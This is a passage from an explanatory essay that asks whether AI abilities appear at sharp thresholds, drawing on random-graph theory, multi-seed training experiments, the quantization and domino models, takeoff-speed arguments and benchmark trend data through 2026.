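| Connected, a million nodes | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 8.4 times |
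| Connected, a thousand nodes | 1.51 times | 2.3 times | 61 times |
| Contains a triangle, any large graph | 2.80 times | 7.8 times | 29,000 times |

The exponent a can affect the width of the transition more than whether the threshold is coarse or sharp. With a = 0.5, the window of the coarse threshold for containing a triangle spans a slightly smaller range of compute than the window of the sharp threshold for connecting a million nodes does with a = 0.1. The width in compute alone therefore doesn't show whether a threshold is coarse or sharp.

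Nobody has measured the exponent a for a language model, and even a single theory can imply very different values depending on whether the elements are concepts or links between skills. In Nayak and Varshney's model, the number of concepts a network can learn grows with its parameters, and therefore as the square root of compute. While most concepts are still unlearned, the share learned would then grow with a = 0.5. But the share of skill pairs that are linked in the same model can rise fivefold with 14% more data, which takes about 30% more compute. In that case a is about 6, and a 24% rise in density would take less than 4% more compute.

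Nobody has measured the number of concepts, n, either. In one calculation, Nayak and Varshney assume 200,000 parameters per concept, which would give Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters, about 350,000 concepts. They use a formula from coding theory in which finite size blurs the jump in peeling by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If a network learned by peeling, a few hundred thousand concepts would be enough to keep the jump quite sharp.

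Density cannot exceed 1, so it cannot follow a power law forever. At moderate densities, it may be more natural to assume that the share of missing elements halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, as Chinchilla's excess loss roughly does. The width could then vary greatly, even with a million elements. Having more than half of them would go from unlikely to likely with 2% more compute, while the same change for completing at least one group of 16 would take 3.3 times as much. If we knew only Rossignol's guarantee and centred the window on one half, crossing it could take nearly 400 times as much. Because a and n are both unknown, these calculations cannot predict the width for any real ability, but they show that calling a transition sharp does not tell us how wide it is.

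### Hundreds of training runs at each size

One can also measure the curve directly by training many networks of each size and counting how many acquire the ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, did this with small transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, a network receives two numbers and must write every number from one to the other. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on numbers of 40 digits. Markers show which digits belong together, and the network writes the answer from the last digit to the first.

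Zhao and colleagues trained 250 networks per size on counting and 200 per size on addition, each from a different seed. They varied the networks' width (attention heads per layer) separately from their depth (number of layers).

At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, even though the networks had the same design and the same kind of training data. Some networks could handle the longer problems, and others almost never got one right. On addition, both the share of successful networks and their average accuracy rose gradually as the networks grew.

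If each training run is one random draw, the share of successful runs plotted against size is the threshold curve f(p), with size in place of density. If the window were narrow, nearly all seeds would fail at one size and succeed at a slightly larger one. On addition, some networks succeeded with two heads per layer, and some still failed with twelve, the largest number tested. Width is proportional to the number of heads, and the number of parameters in the layers grows with the square of the width, so outcomes stayed mixed over a 36-fold range of parameters. That range is hard to reconcile with a narrow window, although it is not exactly the window from 10% to 90%.

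With 200 runs, the measured share has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, small enough to trace such a curve. The ten seeds per size in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* show the same general trend but give a much less precise estimate of the curve. Even if the true success rate were only 75%, there would be about a 6% chance that all ten runs succeed.

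A gradual rise in the chance of success can easily look like a sudden jump when only one model is trained at each size. Suppose the chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. In 57% of cases, every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. In another 41%, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. When Zhao and colleagues drew scaling curves from one run per size, some looked like a step and others were close to a straight line. Using the same seed number does not meaningfully link networks of different sizes, so each curve was a series of separate random draws.

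Exact-match scoring can make a smooth gain look steep, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token of each answer and averaged it over the test problems. This measure has no cutoff, and the runs still formed two groups, so the scoring did not create them. This result counts against the view that better measures will make all jumps disappear, and equally against the view that each ability has its own particular scale, because the networks in both groups were the same size.

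### What did change abruptly

On addition, no networks succeeded at the smallest sizes, and highly successful ones appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two heads per layer. On counting, single-layer networks never succeeded on the longer sequences, however wide they were, although nearly all were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. With two layers and eight heads, about three quarters succeeded. The window in depth for counting was therefore much narrower than the window in width for addition.

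Zhao and colleagues take the first successes to mark the minimum capacity that a task requires. This is plausible for the single-layer networks, since some procedures may need two sequential steps of computation. But such a minimum differs from a random-graph threshold, because with independent elements, any property that is possible at all has some chance of occurring at any density above zero.

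Two details of the experiment may make the first appearance look more abrupt than it is. First, layers and heads come in whole numbers, so even the smallest possible steps are large. Going from one head to two, for example, quadruples the parameters in each layer. Second, the true success rate could still be 1% even if none of 200 runs succeeds.

The most common result also switched abruptly from failure to success, at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failed ones, although the share of successful runs was changing slowly. Someone who trains one network per size will usually get the most common result, and may mistake the size where it switches for the smallest size at which the ability is possible. In these experiments, the first successes came at much smaller sizes.

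Averages can also mislead by hiding changes in the share of runs that succeed. On the counting task with four layers, the average accuracy of all runs fell and then rose as the networks became wider, while the average among successful runs (here, those with more than 50% accuracy) rose throughout. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. In the terms of the threshold argument, the curve f went down before it went up, so extra width cannot simply have added elements that the ability needed.

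### Copies of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole network on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. For each mixture, they trained 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model, each starting with different random weights in those two layers.

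| Share of exam questions in the training data | Results of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All at about 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model did not answer in the required form. Much of the difference between the copies was in whether they had learned the exam's format, rather than in their knowledge. The transition occurred over a roughly fourfold increase in the share of exam questions. On the 10% mixture, a model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about 25% or more, so tripling the size was enough to remove the group of failures.

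The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the answers. A statistical test on the 10% mixture rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on the general training text formed one smooth cluster across the same 80 copies, so a developer who watched only that loss would not have seen the two groups.

Apart from the replaced layers, these copies all share the weights that Qwen2.5 learned in its original training, so they are not independent training runs. The experiment measures how reliably they relearn something the original model could do. It leaves out variation from the earlier stages of training, which might widen the window. Random weights in the last layers might also cause failures that would not occur in ordinary training.

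A grammar experiment with 80 seeds per setting produced a different pattern. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different answers on the test sentences. Three-layer networks scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks followed the English rule every time, and some followed the wrong rule every time.

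Larger networks were more consistent, but some of them consistently followed the wrong rule. Some networks learned this rule even when all the additional training sentences favoured the English one. In the theorems, the probability of a monotone property always reaches 1 when the density does. But if two solutions compete for the same role in a network, the share of successful runs may stay well below 1 as capacity grows, and there may be no size at which nearly every run has the ability.

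### Why the share might rise slowly

An earlier experiment suggests one mechanism. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks to compute the parity of a few relevant bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. They made 50 runs for each combination of network width and number of training examples, and the share of successful runs rose with both.

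According to Edelman and colleagues, a wide network searches in parallel. Every neuron starts with random weights, and a few happen to get weights that let them find the relevant bits with less data. A wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron. They also proved that, for the hardest choice of relevant bits, the probability of success is at most proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training steps. A developer can therefore make up for a small network with longer training, more data or more attempts.

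If a network needed only one lucky neuron to succeed, and each neuron were lucky independently of the others, the width would have to grow almost 22-fold to raise the share of successful runs from 10% to 90%. The threshold would be coarse even with a billion neurons, because one lucky neuron would still be enough. Nobody has shown that Zhao and colleagues' addition networks work this way, but it would fit their gradual curve.

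A wide transition window is also consistent with a sharp threshold in a small system. Suppose the window for some ability covers a 36-fold range of compute. Connectivity in a graph of about 3,000 nodes, which has a sharp threshold, would give this width if density grew as compute to the power 0.1. The appearance of a triangle, which has a coarse threshold, would give the same width if density grew as compute to the power 0.29. To tell these explanations apart, one has to enlarge the system and see whether the window becomes relatively narrower. Zhao and colleagues enlarged the networks but kept each task the same, so their results show the curve for a few fixed tasks in small models and don't settle the question.

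### Does the window narrow in larger systems?

Most of the relevant experiments study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later begins to answer new ones correctly. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 97-hour clock, 90 plus 10 is 3.

Some of these transitions vary little between runs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, trained 30 networks with 500 hidden neurons on half of the possible sums for the 97-hour clock. The seed changed both the starting weights and the training sums. All 30 networks reached 99% accuracy on the remaining sums between the 170th and the 182nd pass through the training data. If we define the ability as 99% accuracy and measure the transition in training time, the whole transition fits within a 7% increase. A trained network can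 therefore have a narrow transition window, but this result concerns training time, for one network size and one task.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, came closer to testing whether a window narrows. They varied the number of hours on the clock from 53 to 397, which raised the number of possible sums from 2,809 to 157,609. They also varied the share of possible sums in the training set, and ran 50 seeds for each combination of clock size and share. Each sum is either in the training set or not, so this share is a density in the same sense as in a random graph.

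Bi and colleagues measured how far each network's internal activity was concentrated in a few dominant patterns, which typically happens when a network has found the general rule. The concentration rose over a broad range of training shares on small clocks, and more steeply, near a share of about 0.4, on larger ones. They also used a statistic that describes the differences between seeds. Its curves for clocks of different sizes crossed at nearly the same share, which physicists regard as a sign of a real transition. The largest differences between seeds also kept growing with the size of the clock, whereas they would level off if the change stayed gradual at every size.

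This is the best evidence that a learning transition can sharpen as a task grows, but the experiment differs from the setting of the theorems in three ways. For each combination, all 50 seeds used the same training set, so the differences between runs came from the starting weights and the course of training, while the theorems average over which elements are present. The networks near the transition also formed one broad group instead of separating into successes and failures, so the measured curve is not a share of successful runs. Finally, the network stayed the same size throughout, and Bi and colleagues expect that its limited capacity would begin to matter on much larger clocks.

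Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, enlarged the network instead of the task. They added increasing amounts of noise to test images and recorded how quickly the accuracy of image classifiers collapsed. Over a thousandfold range of sizes, starting at about 10,000 parameters, the width of the collapse scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.27. With ten times as many parameters, the collapse was a little more than half as wide. This is faster narrowing than 1/ln n, which falls by only a fifth between 10,000 and 100,000, and slower than 1/√n, which falls by two thirds. But each curve shows the accuracy of one trained network over many images, and the network did not gain an ability as the noise changed. A steep curve therefore does not mean that separate training runs would acquire an ability at the same size.

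## What follows for sudden AI progress?

Suppose researchers found an ability with a very narrow window, so that nearly all networks of one size lacked it and nearly all slightly larger ones had it. That discovery would concern a single ability. A forecaster who concludes from it that AI progress as a whole will jump makes four further assumptions:

1. The threshold lies ahead, within reach of the next few models.
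2. Crossing it improves performance by a large amount.
3. Many important abilities have their thresholds at about the same place.
4. Developers raise the density through the window in a short time.

The sharp threshold theorems support none of these assumptions, so each needs its own evidence.

### Where the threshold lies, and how long it takes to cross

A sharp threshold is crossed over a smaller increase in compute than a coarse one, but sharpness doesn't make the crossing come sooner. The threshold may already have been passed, may be just ahead, or may need a larger computer than anyone will build. Suppose a forecaster knows only that an ability will arrive during one of the next eight tenfold increases in compute, each equally likely. The chance that it arrives during the first is one in eight, whether the threshold is sharp or coarse.

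The change at the threshold may also be small. The giant component of a random graph grows smoothly as edges are added, even though it passes any given size at a sharp threshold. Even an ability that goes from absent to perfect hardly affects overall progress if it is one of thousands. That ability could still matter a great deal. For example, a model that became able to break into secure computers would be dangerous even if its average score across all abilities barely moved.

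How long the crossing takes depends on how fast compute grows and how strongly density responds to it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Developers also buy more hardware, and effective compute combines hardware and methods. The table converts the random-graph windows calculated earlier, where density grows as compute to the power a, into time for two rates of growth in effective compute.

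| Property | a | Tenfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, a million nodes (sharp) | 0.5 | 2 months | 5 months |
| Connected, a million nodes (sharp) | 0.1 | 11 months | 23 months |
| Contains a triangle (coarse) | 0.5 | 11 months | 22 months |
| Contains a triangle (coarse) | 0.1 | 4.5 years | 9.4 years |

A sharp threshold can therefore take two years to cross, while a coarse one can take less than a year. The public also sees only released models, so if releases are six months apart, any ability that develops in less time can seem to appear all at once.

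### Many small steps make a smooth curve

Overall progress could be smooth even if every ability appeared abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this idea to reconcile smooth scaling laws with sudden abilities. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces called quanta. Each quantum is either learned or not, like an element in the threshold argument, and networks learn the most frequently used quanta first.

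The share of predictions that use the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive constant. Learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every prediction that uses it. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its excess loss comes from the remaining ones and is roughly proportional to n^(−α), the sum of their shares. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network. The excess loss then follows a power law in size, as it does in real networks.

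For α = 0.4, the value Michaud and colleagues used in an experiment, the first quantum is used in 32% of predictions, the tenth in 1.3% and the hundredth in 0.05%.

| Quanta learned | Excess loss remaining | Share of the remainder that the next quantum removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 32% |
| 10 | 31% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.004% |

Every quantum here has a perfectly sharp threshold. But once the network has learned a thousand of them, learning the next one changes the remaining loss by one part in 2,500, which is too small to notice in the total.

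Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. Each subtask was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. Networks failed at a subtask below a rough network size or amount of data, and succeeded above it. The average loss over all the subtasks fell approximately as a power law. This shows that many abrupt improvements can average out to a smooth decline in loss, but the task was built out of separate pieces, so the result doesn't show that language has the same structure.

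The evidence from language is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They attribute this to most tokens requiring several quanta to predict. Gradual learning would produce the same pattern, so the result is compatible with their quantization model but doesn't confirm it.

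*Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative to the quantization model, the domino model, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another. The quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time. The domino model predicts the same power-law exponent for training time as for network size, which seems closer to published results. In both models, total loss falls smoothly even though each skill is learned in an all-or-nothing way. A smooth scaling law is therefore no evidence that individual abilities arrive gradually, nor does the abrupt arrival of one ability suggest that total loss will drop suddenly.

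### What would make the steps coincide

Abilities that each appear suddenly add up to smooth overall progress only if their thresholds are scattered. Suppose 100 equally important abilities each appear all at once, at thresholds spread randomly over four tenfold increases in compute. Each doubling of compute then typically adds between 5 and 10 abilities. With 10,000 abilities, nearly every doubling adds between 7% and 8% of them, and progress looks steady.

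Now suppose that 40 of the 100 abilities also need one common ability, such as keeping to a long plan. Any of the 40 that are otherwise ready appear only once it does. If the common ability appears a tenth of the way through the range, about 4 of the 40 appear with it. If it appears halfway through, about 20 do, and if it appears nine tenths of the way through, about 36 do. An overall jump therefore requires a prerequisite that is both widely shared and late. Networks probably learn many shared skills early, because so much of the training text requires them. The most plausible late prerequisites are skills that ordinary text rarely requires.

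The other possibility is that thresholds are coupled, as in the peeling model of Liao and colleagues, where skills of different classes help to unlock one another and all jump together. Arora and Goyal observe that, in practice, skills "tend to emerge roughly together", but they add that most tasks improve gradually and at different rates. Their observation therefore describes correlated gradual improvement rather than a shared jump. The strong correlations between benchmarks are no better evidence for coupled thresholds, because a density that rises smoothly for all skills would also produce them.

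### The case for continuity and the case for a jump

The dispute over sudden AI progress is older than the research on emergent abilities and mostly rests on other arguments. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even then, growth would be faster than ever before. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought developers would build moderately useful AI before extremely powerful AI, and many competitors would immediately put the earlier systems to use.

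A sharp threshold would weaken this argument if one model were useless and the next transformative, with no moderate version between them. Christiano considered a possibility of this kind, a "universality threshold" above which a system can keep improving its own thinking instead of getting stuck, but doubted that it would cause a fast takeoff. The quantization model supports his doubt because its thresholds are scattered. Even if each ability appears suddenly, a system with half of the relevant abilities is a moderate version.

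The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, and found ten events that each advanced progress by more than a century. One was the atomic bomb, which greatly increased the explosive power of a given weight of material. Such large jumps happen, but they are rare, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one in AI.

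Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, offered such a reason in essays from 2008. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if each produces slightly more. Yudkowsky argued that AI could pass a similar point, where each improvement it makes to itself leads to more than one further improvement.

Yudkowsky's argument resembles the threshold argument, because a cascade in a random graph also takes off when the average number of successors passes 1. But his argument depends on feedback, with AI speeding up AI research. Its successors are improvements to AI that follow one another over months or years. In the peeling model, the successors are skills that one learner unlocks from a fixed set of texts, and the jump happens without AI doing any research. Feedback can also make progress sudden without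 a sharp threshold. If AI's research ability takes a year to double, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, all the doublings after the first fit into the second year, although the curve never has a break.

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent forecast of a fast takeoff, is of this second kind. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027 by taking over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had been at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised that to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, though Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it.

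A common objection is that AI can speed up only part of the work. If agents did 80% of research ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 3.6 times faster overall. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 5 times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) finds that the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments with coding agents. It nevertheless predicts that overall progress will lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

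Another objection is that benchmarks may exaggerate how much research AI can do, in which case the feedback is weaker than they suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared the length of research tasks that agents complete inside two companies with the length that benchmark trends imply. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. None of the evidence on either side bears on whether individual abilities have sharp thresholds.

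### Fast, surprising and discontinuous

Progress is fast when a measure rises steeply, surprising when it exceeds what people predicted, and discontinuous when one step covers what would have taken many years at the earlier rate. Progress up to late 2026 has clearly been fast and has surprised most forecasters, but there is little sign of a large discontinuity.

The most useful measure for this purpose is a single scale that Ho and colleagues built from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model m has one capability C, each benchmark b has one difficulty D, and the score depends on the difference:

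score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α_b sets how steep it is for a particular benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The formula includes neither dates nor compute, so it does not determine how fast capability grows. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

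Steady progress on this scale can produce a steep rise in scores on a single benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 8, going from 10% to 90% takes 0.55 units, or one year at the average rate. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models improved even faster at the strategy game Slay the Spire. In six months, these models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of their games at its basic difficulty.

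Steady growth on the scale also corresponds to fast growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Ho and colleagues compared the scale with the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. A gain of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks more than seven times as long.

The scale does contain one apparent break. Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and updated version of the same measure. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

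In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested what kind of break this was by fitting eight types of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described this progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted almost as well. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

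On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and the best ordinary model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Ordinary models had been improving by 6 points a year, so the initial jump of 7.5 points equaled about 15 months of progress. The scores are uncertain by several points, but even a jump twice as large would be far smaller than the jumps of a century or more that AI Impacts found.

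The cause also matters, because the threshold argument is about what happens when developers do more of the same thing. Around that time they changed their methods by using much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and by letting models compute for longer before answering. These methods may have worked only because the underlying models had already passed some threshold, but we can't tell that from trends in scores.

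Reasoning models then improved at a steady 14 points a year. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record rose 12 times, from 137 to 162. The largest step was 6 points, from OpenAI's first small reasoning model to the full o1, and every other step was about 3 points or less. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The earlier trend would have reached about 168 by then, so this score came about five months early. It could be the start of another acceleration, but one score is not enough to establish that.

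OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, also shows a fast rise in the company's estimates of how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Measurements from two dates cannot distinguish a jump from a steady climb. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This spread would be expected if abilities develop at different times, and it is hard to reconcile with a single threshold for all research skills.

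### Who was surprised?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, also underestimated progress.

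A modest error in forecasting capability can produce a large error in a predicted benchmark score. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best models will score 30% on a benchmark with a slope of 8, and they score 90%. The two scores are 0.38 units of capability apart, or about eight months of progress at the average rate. Any S-shaped curve magnifies errors this way in its steep middle part.

Surprise at AI progress is poor evidence of a discontinuity, because it depends on the forecast as much as on the technology. A METR employee made predictions for 2026 on January 14 and a month later considered those on software engineering "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Yet progress over the same period was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted.

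### Forecasting from trends and testing at close intervals

The threshold argument shows that smooth inputs do not guarantee smooth outputs, so a particular dangerous ability may develop suddenly even while a developer sees the loss fall steadily. But the argument cannot be used to estimate how likely a jump is, when it would happen or how large it would be, and it is no reason to expect all abilities to arrive together.

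Trends are therefore more reliable for broad averages than for single abilities. Ho and colleagues found that a straight trend line drawn in September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, would have only slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. A prediction from the same line for the score on one steep benchmark could have been wrong by half the scale.

Watching a trend for breaks is possible but unreliable. In simulations, the method of Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. If a real doubling occurred in one period out of five and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Measurement is also getting harder, as METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a post on abilities relevant to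 AI research. A test cannot show a jump once the strongest models get nearly everything right.

For a single ability, a developer can learn more by testing models of closely spaced sizes. If the window covers an eightfold range of compute, the whole rise may fall between two models when each uses ten times as much compute as the last, whereas doubling the compute each time will put about three models inside the window. Even with doubling, a window covering only a 1.5-fold range would fall between neighbouring models about 40% of the time. Because chance can make one run succeed and the next fail, the developer also has to train each size with several seeds, which is affordable only for small models.

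Looking for rare successes is a less expensive way to get early warning. If the odds of success grow by a constant factor with each doubling of compute, going from a 0.1% success rate to 10% takes slightly more doublings than going from 10% to 90%. A developer who runs several thousand attempts can detect a success rate of about 0.1%, and so gets about twice as much warning before the rate reaches 90% as one who notices the ability only at 10%. This doesn't help with an ability that has no early successes. New training methods call for new tests even when compute has hardly changed, because the clearest break in past progress came with a change of method.
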